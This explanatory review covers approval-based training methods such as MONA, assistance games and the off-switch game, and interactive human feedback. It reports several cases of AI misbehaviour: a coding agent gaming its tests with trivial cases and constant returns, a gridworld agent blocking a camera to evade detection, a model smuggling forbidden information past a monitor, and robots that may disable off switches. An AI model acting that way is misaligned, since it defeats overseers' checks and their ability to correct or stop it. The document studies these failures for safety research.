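After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The program passed every test, and returning `A` instead of `sorted(A)` saved eight characters, which raised its reward by 0.016. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. It had shown signs of this earlier, on a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of words, when it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

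The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. It also came across the cheating strategy during training but didn't adopt it, because writing easy tests brought no immediate extra reward.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement through training, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think the prompt affected what the agents tried and learned, so the experiment is better evidence about which strategy each method rewards than about how often a normally prompted model would cheat.

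### A camera and two boxes

Longer plans were easier to study in a four-by-four gridworld, a simple simulated board of squares. The agent can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box falling into the hole, so the agent should deliver one box. But it can also block the camera with one box, push the other in undetected, and then push in the first. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalties total at most half a point and delivering the second box always raises the score.

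The team calculated approval from a policy that delivers only one box, using that policy's expected future score from each position. They then varied the optimization horizon. The agent learned to block the camera with longer horizons, but not with a horizon of one step, which is MONA. When the team added random noise to the approval, the agent failed at the task more often and needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise they could still find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

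Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the same task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which analysed the team's released data, reports that by the end of training the ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as the designers intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In another run, the team started from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so the method does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

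Their remaining experiment used loan applications, where ordinary training taught a model to smuggle forbidden information past a monitor and MONA did not.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who wants better forecasts might try the action and see what happens. The team tested a version of this in the loan task by having a frozen model complete the episode after the agent's first step and using the result as the approval for that step. The agent still had a horizon of one step, so it had no reason to cooperate with its future self. But it could cooperate just as well with the frozen model, and the hacking came back because the agent learned to write things that swayed that model's decision.

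Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, or for real, and uses the reward they get.
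5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards.

The last is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. The main experiments used the second, and the frozen model is an example of the fourth. A prediction market could fail even though nobody has seen the outcome. Traders might notice that an action will lead to a high reward through a hack and bid up its price, and the overseer would then approve the action without knowing about the hack. The team tested only some of these constructions and left the rest to future work.

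### What a single step still allows

MONA doesn't prevent a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, because this happens within a single reply. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. This didn't increase its reward in the end, but only because such programs were long and the reward penalized length. Letting the agent explain its action gives the overseer better information, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer. Another method, decoupled approval, uses feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes.

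Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks within one step are easier to detect and usually less dangerous, because designers can choose steps small enough to evaluate. That seems right for clicking a link or making a small change to a file. But for a very capable system, steps might have to be very short to prevent anything dangerous from happening within one, and the team grants that nobody knows how short. Although training under MONA doesn't reward it, an agent could also work out for itself that one acceptable-looking action would commit its future selves to some plan.

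### Do errors fail gracefully?

Christiano argued that mistakes in an approval-directed system would do less harm than mistakes in a goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do mediocre work and somebody will notice, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. Arthur also needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they would disapprove of being killed and approve of being consulted. Christiano therefore expected that any system that started out roughly right would keep consulting its user, who could correct the remaining mistakes. He saw a possible exception if the designers accidentally specified the wrong overseer, who would have a reason to approve of actions that kept Hugh from noticing.

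Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI safety researcher, was less optimistic. A system that predicts human approval might learn a general rule, such as that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, with a slightly wrong idea of what utility is. The rule could fit every ordinary case and still, in an unusual one, lead the system to recommend killing the user and predict that the user would approve. Christiano answered that any human would find this a comically bad prediction. He saw the question as how hard it is for a machine to notice that such a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

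Another researcher, Ryan Carey, pointed out that the reply works better for a system that samples from the things people normally do than for one that searches for the highest rating. Suppose a predictor is accurate except that it wildly overrates one action in 100,000. A system that picks a plausible action at random will almost never choose an overrated one, but a system that scores a million actions and takes the best will find about ten overrated actions and probably choose one of them.

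Careless ratings of ordinary actions probably do only limited harm. In the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' summary of MONA, one reply describes an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on the menu, but would then approve of going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Carey's point applies to errors that a search can find, and Christiano's argument gives much less protection against those. The gridworld results are consistent with both arguments. Some noise in the approval mostly made the agent fail, but with very noisy approval it hacked more than with no approval.

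### The cost in ability

An agent that needs approval for each action misses good ideas that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made AlphaGo's 37th move difficult or impossible to learn, since even top players first took it for a blunder. They intended the method for more capable systems, in cases where nobody trusts the measured reward, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could usually detect and fix.

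In theory, an agent can be trained on approval without losing much reward. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect from the resulting position. The agent then chooses the best next action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval is instead based on the best possible play, the agent plays optimally. But both results are about measured reward. If a hack earns the most measured reward, approval based on a perfect prediction of that reward would favor the hack, which is why the team based its gridworld approval on a policy that delivers only one box.

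Real approval will be worse than this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the calculated approval with simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so this is weak evidence of safety. Training was also short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. It remains open whether longer training would make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

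Christiano proposed solving the problem of ability by strengthening the overseer along with the agent. Hugh could use other AI systems to help him judge, and could take days over a decision that Arthur makes in seconds. Hugh could be less clever than Arthur, as long as he could follow Arthur's reasoning. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for building such a team, known as iterated distillation and amplification, would ever produce very powerful AI. He gives the example of a system that is inventing nanotechnology and considers "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. An imitation of today's human supervisor can't rate that idea, because the supervisor doesn't know what it means.

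### Pride as an example

Byrnes nevertheless thinks the basic idea of approval-directed agents is worth saving, because he believes people already work this way when they act out of pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The trick would impress Hugh later if it worked, but while Alex is considering it, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan.

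Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", which produces a pleasant feeling when we think of ourselves as the kind of person we admire. The imagined Hugh takes the place of the present human in Demski's account. Byrnes argues that if this happens in human brains, it is compatible with powerful general intelligence, and something similar might be possible in an AI that learns as brains do. He grants that Alex may still deceive Hugh if other motives outweigh his pride, and says he doesn't know whether any of this leads to safe AI.

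In the discussion that followed, one commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. The commenter also thought that people who work on philosophy and long-term strategy mostly seek the approval of other living people, and that very able people may prefer mathematics because others can check their work there. Byrnes replied that he was interested in what a brain can do, not what people mostly do. Some people stick to a virtue they are proud of even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. This supports his claim that the mechanism exists but leaves the question about drift open. It may even make the question more pressing, since a person like that is also hard to correct.

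Another commenter suggested that Alex might be honest partly out of prudence, because Hugh would turn against him if he found out about a lie. The commenter also wondered what would happen if an AI system sought approval from other AI systems instead of people. Byrnes considers similar worries in a follow-up essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He considers whether an AI might care about the wrong group, whether human virtues depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligence, and whether desires for particular outcomes might eventually crowd out the desire to be virtuous. He thinks a capable system would need both kinds of desire, so it couldn't avoid the last problem by having no goals.

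### Actual and predicted approval

Whether Hugh's judgment is part of the objective depends on where the ratings come from. Suppose Hugh gets tired of being late and lowers his rating of the detour from 0.995 to 0.98, while the roads and the risk stay the same. If his actual ratings are the score, crossing is now the better action, at 0.99 against 0.98. Hugh's judgment is therefore constitutive, because changing it changed what counts as success. The test also requires his ratings to respond to what Arthur proposes, which they do as long as Hugh pays attention.

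Now suppose the score comes from a predictor trained on last month's ratings. The predictor still gives the detour 0.995, and Arthur still takes it. Hugh's earlier judgments helped produce the predictor, but his present judgment doesn't affect the score. If the developer retrains the predictor every month, Hugh's new rating will eventually count, but only after Arthur has made many decisions without it.

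Christiano's original definition falls between these cases. It defines success by the rating Hugh *would* give after a few hours of thought. The 0.98 he gives when irritable is then only evidence of that rating, and it may be misleading if he would return to 0.995 on reflection. Hugh may never make the judgment that defines success, and Arthur can only estimate it.

In MONA's equation, $r^A$ can be a person's rating or a machine's, but in the published experiments it was never a person's. A fixed language model rated the tests, and the gridworld approval came from a calculation. The experiments are therefore good evidence about short horizons, but they do not show how an agent behaves when a human overseer's judgment is part of its objective.

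That difference also affects the incentive to manipulate Hugh. If Hugh's actual rating is the score, Arthur gains by influencing Hugh as he gives the rating. If a fixed predictor supplies the score, Arthur gains nothing by persuading the real Hugh, whose opinion no longer affects it, although Arthur may still exploit the predictor's mistakes. Alex's pride works like the predictor, in that if the real Hugh came to think white lies were harmless and Alex never heard about it, Alex would still be too proud to tell one.

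## Assistance games: serving a goal that only the human knows

An assistance game scores the machine on what the person actually wants, which the machine never sees directly. What the person says or does while the machine is running, including reaching for the off switch, is only evidence of what they want. If the score were instead Hugh's rating of an action, the machine would be scored on that rating even when he gave it carelessly.

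Assistance games grew out of *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches somebody act and infers the reward function that would make their behaviour optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using this method to align a machine. First, a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning may learn that coffee is rewarding and start getting it for itself instead of for them. Second, somebody who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. Showing the robot where the spare coffee is would teach it more, but inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is simply making coffee.

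### The game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the standard form of assistance game, has two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$. Its definition consists of:

- a set of states of the world, $s$
- a set of actions for the human, $a^H$, and another for the robot, $a^R$
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set of possible values for a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants
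- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which gives both players the same reward
- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know
- a discount rate $\gamma$

At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from the prior and stays fixed throughout the game. Only the human sees it. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for $\theta$, so neither player needs to track the whole history.

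### Why the human should teach

In one example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that expects people to act this way learns only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

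For any $\theta$, making two staples leads to a total value of $92(1-\theta)$, making two paperclips leads to $92\theta$, and making one of each leads to 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting alone would do this only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid and then leaving it to navigate by itself. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one visited the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations.

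Teaching works only if the robot interprets it correctly. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a game in which the human is also still learning which option is best. The human can use their actions purely as a code to tell the robot what they have learned. This can work as well as any possible strategy, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot uses a different code to interpret the actions.

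### What an off switch is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same reasoning to shutting a machine down. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or presses the off switch, for 0. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it, with mean $\mu$.

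Without the human, the robot's best choice is to act if $\mu$ is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which earns $\max(\mu, 0)$ on average. A rational human lets the action through exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting earns $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. The gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mu, 0)$$

This is never negative, since the human keeps the good cases and removes the bad ones. If the robot's distribution for $U$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

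$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below the one given. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, this comes to $0.5 \times 0.691 + 0.352 = 0.698$. Acting at once earns 0.5, so waiting gains 0.198. The gain comes from the 31% of cases in which the action would do harm and the human stops it. It shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ it is only 0.002.

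The result depends on the human pressing the switch *because* the action is bad. If lightning shut the robot down just as often, the shutdowns would carry no information about $U$, and the robot would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

### How much error the switch can tolerate

People make mistakes, and the robot has to allow for them. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, however much is at stake. In the same example, waiting then earns $0.698(1-e) - 0.198e$, so the gain is

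$$\Delta = 0.198 - 0.896e$$

At an error rate of 10% the gain is 0.108, and it falls to zero at about 22%. Above that rate, a robot that maximizes the human's expected utility will bypass the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets the action through with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means more error. At $\beta = 0.5$, the human lets through 27% of actions worth −0.5 but only 2% of those worth −2, and the gain is about 0.105. At $\beta = 1$, the human lets through 38% and 12%, and the gain is exactly zero. For a normal distribution and this kind of error, waiting helps only if $\beta < \sigma^2 / 2|\mu|$, so when the robot is more certain of its estimate, waiting helps only if the human makes fewer errors.

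In some cases, bypassing the human seems right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the choice to bypass the human as depending on how confident the machine is in its own decision and in the human's. If the machine is wrong about either, it may bypass somebody who was right to object.

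A designer could make the robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence supports is worse at picking a good action to propose, especially when it has many to choose from.

### AssistanceZero

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human has a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players get 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake.

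A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward also depended on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong, so the clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding another training signal raised its share of the house to only 7%. The team also warned that an assistant rewarded this way might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks.

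AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its network also predicts which block belongs at each position in the finished house and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions to plan.

The team compared it with two other assistants. One had learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as code-completion tools predict a programmer's next line. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. All three worked with the same simulated human:

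| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with different assistants. Their average helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale were 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall one block too high and the human removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

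This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale. However, Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would have required people to judge individual moves. The assistant's quality depended on the simulated human used in training. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Simulations that assumed people act nearly optimally predicted real behaviour badly and produced the worst assistants.

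Conversation is harder to model because the possible goals are open-ended and people change their minds. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the framework to language-model agents, which keep a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language. A user can read the goals and the probability assigned to each. In three test domains, tracking goals explicitly helped the agents act on users' preferences.

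### What the newer theory assumes about people

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of finding a good strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides algorithms that do have a guarantee, for a game that repeats over $T$ rounds. The players earn at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and the per-round shortfall approaches zero as play continues. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists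 doubt.

The guarantee requires the human to behave very unusually. In each round, they must work out a plan for both players from all their past preferences, carry out their own part, and change plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Their preferences may vary from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The assistant must also see the reward after every round. In practice, somebody would have to supply that reward, and if it were the human's own rating, the assistant could presumably gain by influencing it.

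*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that becomes impossible to correct because it takes people too literally. In the paper's example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human may want shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot gives A a prior probability $b$ and assumes that people build as if they were alone. Somebody who wants A will certainly place a block at the side, while somebody who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for A is

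$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and puts its block at the side. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the human gets B whatever they do.

The robot can solve this by assuming that the human is teaching. A person who wants B should start on top, because even a robot that interprets actions literally can then infer exactly what they want. A block at the side must therefore mean A. With this assumption, the robot builds the right shape whatever its prior, and signalling takes no extra work, because the first move in building each shape can identify it.

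Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for games with such free and distinct signals, provided the human is fully rational and chooses actions to teach the robot. A real person who wanted B and carelessly started at the side would get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that, even if the robot's model of people is wrong, a robot that responds more strongly to what the human does gives the human more control. That seems true for someone who has learned the convention, but not for someone who doesn't know it exists.

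Other researchers have questioned whether people always know what they prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a robot that learns a utility function from the preferences a human reveals between options. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the utility it has learned, and even then it may disable the switch.

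Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that some apparent irrationality comes from how developers ask people for their preferences. People who compare two chatbot answers usually have to pick one, even if they can't compare them. They may then pick at random and reverse their choice next time, which the robot treats as error. For example, if half of someone's choices were between incomparable options and they tossed a coin for each, the robot might estimate an error rate of 25%, above the 22% at which deferring stopped being worthwhile in the off-switch example. Benavoli et al. propose letting people say that they can't compare the options, and having the robot learn incomplete preferences. This still assumes that people have stable preferences about the options they *can* compare.

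*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that if some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, an assistance game has no true utility function to estimate. A robot can be uncertain about *which* utility function a person has without allowing that they may have none. Benavoli's remedy handles the choices that people can't make, but an assistant may still have to act in those cases, and the person's preferences won't determine what it should do.

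### Is the human part of the objective?

Human judgment has a constitutive role if changing it changes the value of the same outcome. In the office supplies example, 90 staples are worth 45.9 to a human whose $\theta$ is 0.49, but would be worth 36 if $\theta$ were 0.6. Frowning at the staples doesn't change their value. So $\theta$ has a constitutive role, while what the human communicates during the game has an evidential one.

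The other half of the test is whether the judgment responds to what the system does. The human's reactions do, but $\theta$ doesn't, because the game fixes $\theta$ at the start. Hugh's actual rating passes both halves of the test, while neither the reactions nor $\theta$ does.

AssistanceZero involves even less live human judgment. In training, $\theta$ came from a dataset of houses and the clues to it came from a simulated human. The study used real participants, but the researchers assigned them houses at random. It therefore measured how well the assistant inferred a goal from behaviour, not whether the participants wanted that goal.

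Benavoli and colleagues make an exception for shutdown. They argue that a robot cannot be both useful and reliably willing to shut down if its preference about shutdown is independent of what the person says. They propose that once the person tells the robot to shut down, continuing to run becomes so bad that no success at the task can compensate. The instruction then has a constitutive role, because whether finishing the job counts as success or failure depends on it.

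In the ordinary game, the human's reactions serve only as evidence about $\theta$, which on one reading protects people from manipulation. If the robot tricks someone into a good reaction, $\theta$ stays the same and the robot loses information. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this a major advantage over training on ratings. In an influence diagram of the game, no arrow leads from the robot's actions to $\theta$, so the robot has no control incentive over it. This holds only if the robot can't change what people want. The protection also doesn't cover the human's actions, which affect the outcome, so a robot may still gain by preventing an error-prone human from using the switch.

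The protection also depends on how developers compute the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots with a second language model that is given the user's task and judges whether the conversation achieved it. The chatbot would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user, though it might still get one for fooling the judge.

The other reading is that the human becomes dispensable once the machine can get its evidence elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the switch is the only source of information about $U$. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn $U$ from those sources and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell also showed that a robot can do better than the human it serves only if it sometimes departs from orders. If its model of the human leaves out something the person cares about, it may keep making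 mistakes indefinitely.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that training on an inferred reward often encourages assistants to complete tasks by themselves. They instead train an assistant to increase the person's *empowerment*, or ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This suggests that people like an assistant that leaves more of the task to them, although the study did not test an assistance game directly.

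A defender of assistance games could argue that wanting to decide for oneself is a preference, so it belongs in $\theta$. The definition allows this, because the reward can depend on the human's actions as well as on the result. But this works only if the designer includes that preference among the possible goals. In the Minecraft game the reward counted only blocks, so an assistant that guessed the whole house correctly and built it before the human placed any would have earned a perfect score.

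## Live human feedback used as reward

With live feedback, a person reacts while the system acts, and training makes the behaviour that got good reactions more frequent. A reaction such as a frown can itself be the reward, whereas an assistance game treats it as evidence of what the person wants. Researchers began with one trainer and one simple game. Software companies now collect the same kind of signal from people doing their own work.

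### From a key press to a changed policy

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, a trainer watches an agent play a game and presses one key for good and another for bad. The agent ignores the game's own score. It learns a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, that predicts how the trainer will react to action $a$ in situation $s$, and repeats three steps:

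1. It takes the action with the highest predicted reaction.
2. If the trainer presses a key, it subtracts the prediction from the actual reaction to get an error.
3. It shifts the model by a fraction of that error.

Suppose the agent predicted a reward of 0.2, the trainer's key press is worth 1, and the agent corrects a tenth of the error. The new prediction is $0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.28$. If the trainer does nothing, the agent leaves its model unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped watching. The agent doesn't usually need to try actions at random, since repeated punishment lowers an action's predicted reward until another action has a higher one.

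In fast games, it is unclear which action a trainer's key press refers to. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one, and the agent picks a new action at each time step, about every 0.15 seconds. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was responding to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit. The step before it gets 25%, because a quarter of the range falls within it, and the two steps before that get 37.5% each. The agent then updates its model on a mixture of these steps, weighted by credit.

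Tetris is slow enough for trainers to judge each piece. Nine people trained agents, which cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. Among the other methods compared, the best performer in the third game cleared 5 lines and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that search over whole strategies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

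TAMER treats a trainer's key press as a direct label for an action, without adding up future reactions. Knox and Stone argued for this because an attentive trainer has already considered the action's long-term effects. MONA relies on its overseer's foresight in much the same way, except that a TAMER trainer sees an action's first effects before reacting.

### The same step, praised or punished

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright"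 dog took a needlessly long detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long detour.

Everyone saw the same first step in that round. People who had been watching the bad dog gave it an average rating of +9.8, those who had been watching the alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had been watching the good dog gave it −10.8. The ratings therefore depended on what the learner had been doing before. TAMER tries to learn a fixed function of situation and action, which can't represent that dependence.

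MacGlashan and colleagues proposed reading feedback as a comparison. The *advantage* of an action is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy throughout. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. For a dog that nearly always crosses the green squares, the detour has an advantage of about +6. For a dog that nearly always takes the shortest route, it has an advantage of about −4.

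Their algorithm, COACH, uses the trainer's feedback $f$ in place of the advantage and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ scales the change, and dividing by the action's probability compensates for frequent actions getting feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

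The dog experiment only roughly supports the comparison between human feedback and advantage. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, but people gave it feedback of −18.3. Perhaps they were punishing it for failing to improve. The results show that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but they don't show that people compute advantages.

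The comparison does explain why trainers give less praise as a learner improves. TAMER can treat fainter praise as a sign that a good action has become worse, and unlearn it. In COACH, praise that fades to zero leaves the policy unchanged. To account for the trainer's delay, COACH shifts feedback back a fixed number of steps and spreads it over earlier actions using an *eligibility trace*, a record of recent actions that gives older ones less weight. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It made a decision every 33 milliseconds, or roughly 6 to 24 decisions in the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds a person takes to react.

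### Why a learner may circle forever

It might seem better to let the agent plan ahead and maximize the sum of the trainer's reactions. But suppose that a trainer gives a robot an encouraging 0.5 for each step that looks reasonable and 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the task. If the robot can walk in a circle of reasonable-looking steps, then with a discount factor of 0.95 circling forever is worth

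$$0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.95^2 \times 0.5 + \cdots = \frac{0.5}{1-0.95} = 10$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth about 50, while finishing is worth only 1 even when the robot is one step from the goal, so the robot never finishes. Finishing is better only when the discount factor is below one half.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem and showed that trainers cause it in practice. Of 46 people who had trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents, 45 gave more positive than negative reward overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game received more praise than punishment.

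The 2014 study used models of 19 Mountain Car trainers as reward functions, each with different discount factors. With a factor of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. These agents failed at the task but collected more predicted human reward than they did with a factor of 0. In a second experiment, people trained a robot to navigate a grid while it was learning under one of five discount factors. Its success rate fell as the factor rose, and 86.6% of the trainers gave net positive reward for at least one circuit that the robot could repeat forever.

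Some trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor. At 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise, and one person training at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. But the researchers thought designers should choose an objective that suits how people naturally give feedback.

This helps explain why earlier systems used short horizons. Most had discount factors of 0.7 to 0.9, and TAMER in effect used 0, while conventional reinforcement learning rarely uses one below 0.9. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value. With a short horizon, though, the trainer has to micromanage each step and can't just tell the agent where the goal is.

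Knox and Stone also found a way to lengthen the horizon. They sent the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and treated the whole session as one continuous task. If the trainer keeps giving 0.5 per step, finishing is now worth at least $1 + 0.95 \times 10 = 10.5$, which is more than circling is worth. With this change, people successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99. These agents could learn where the goal was, which helps if the usual route is blocked. The problem partly returned when the algorithm mostly updated its estimates for places near the robot, as many practical algorithms do.

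### Coding tools that train on acceptance

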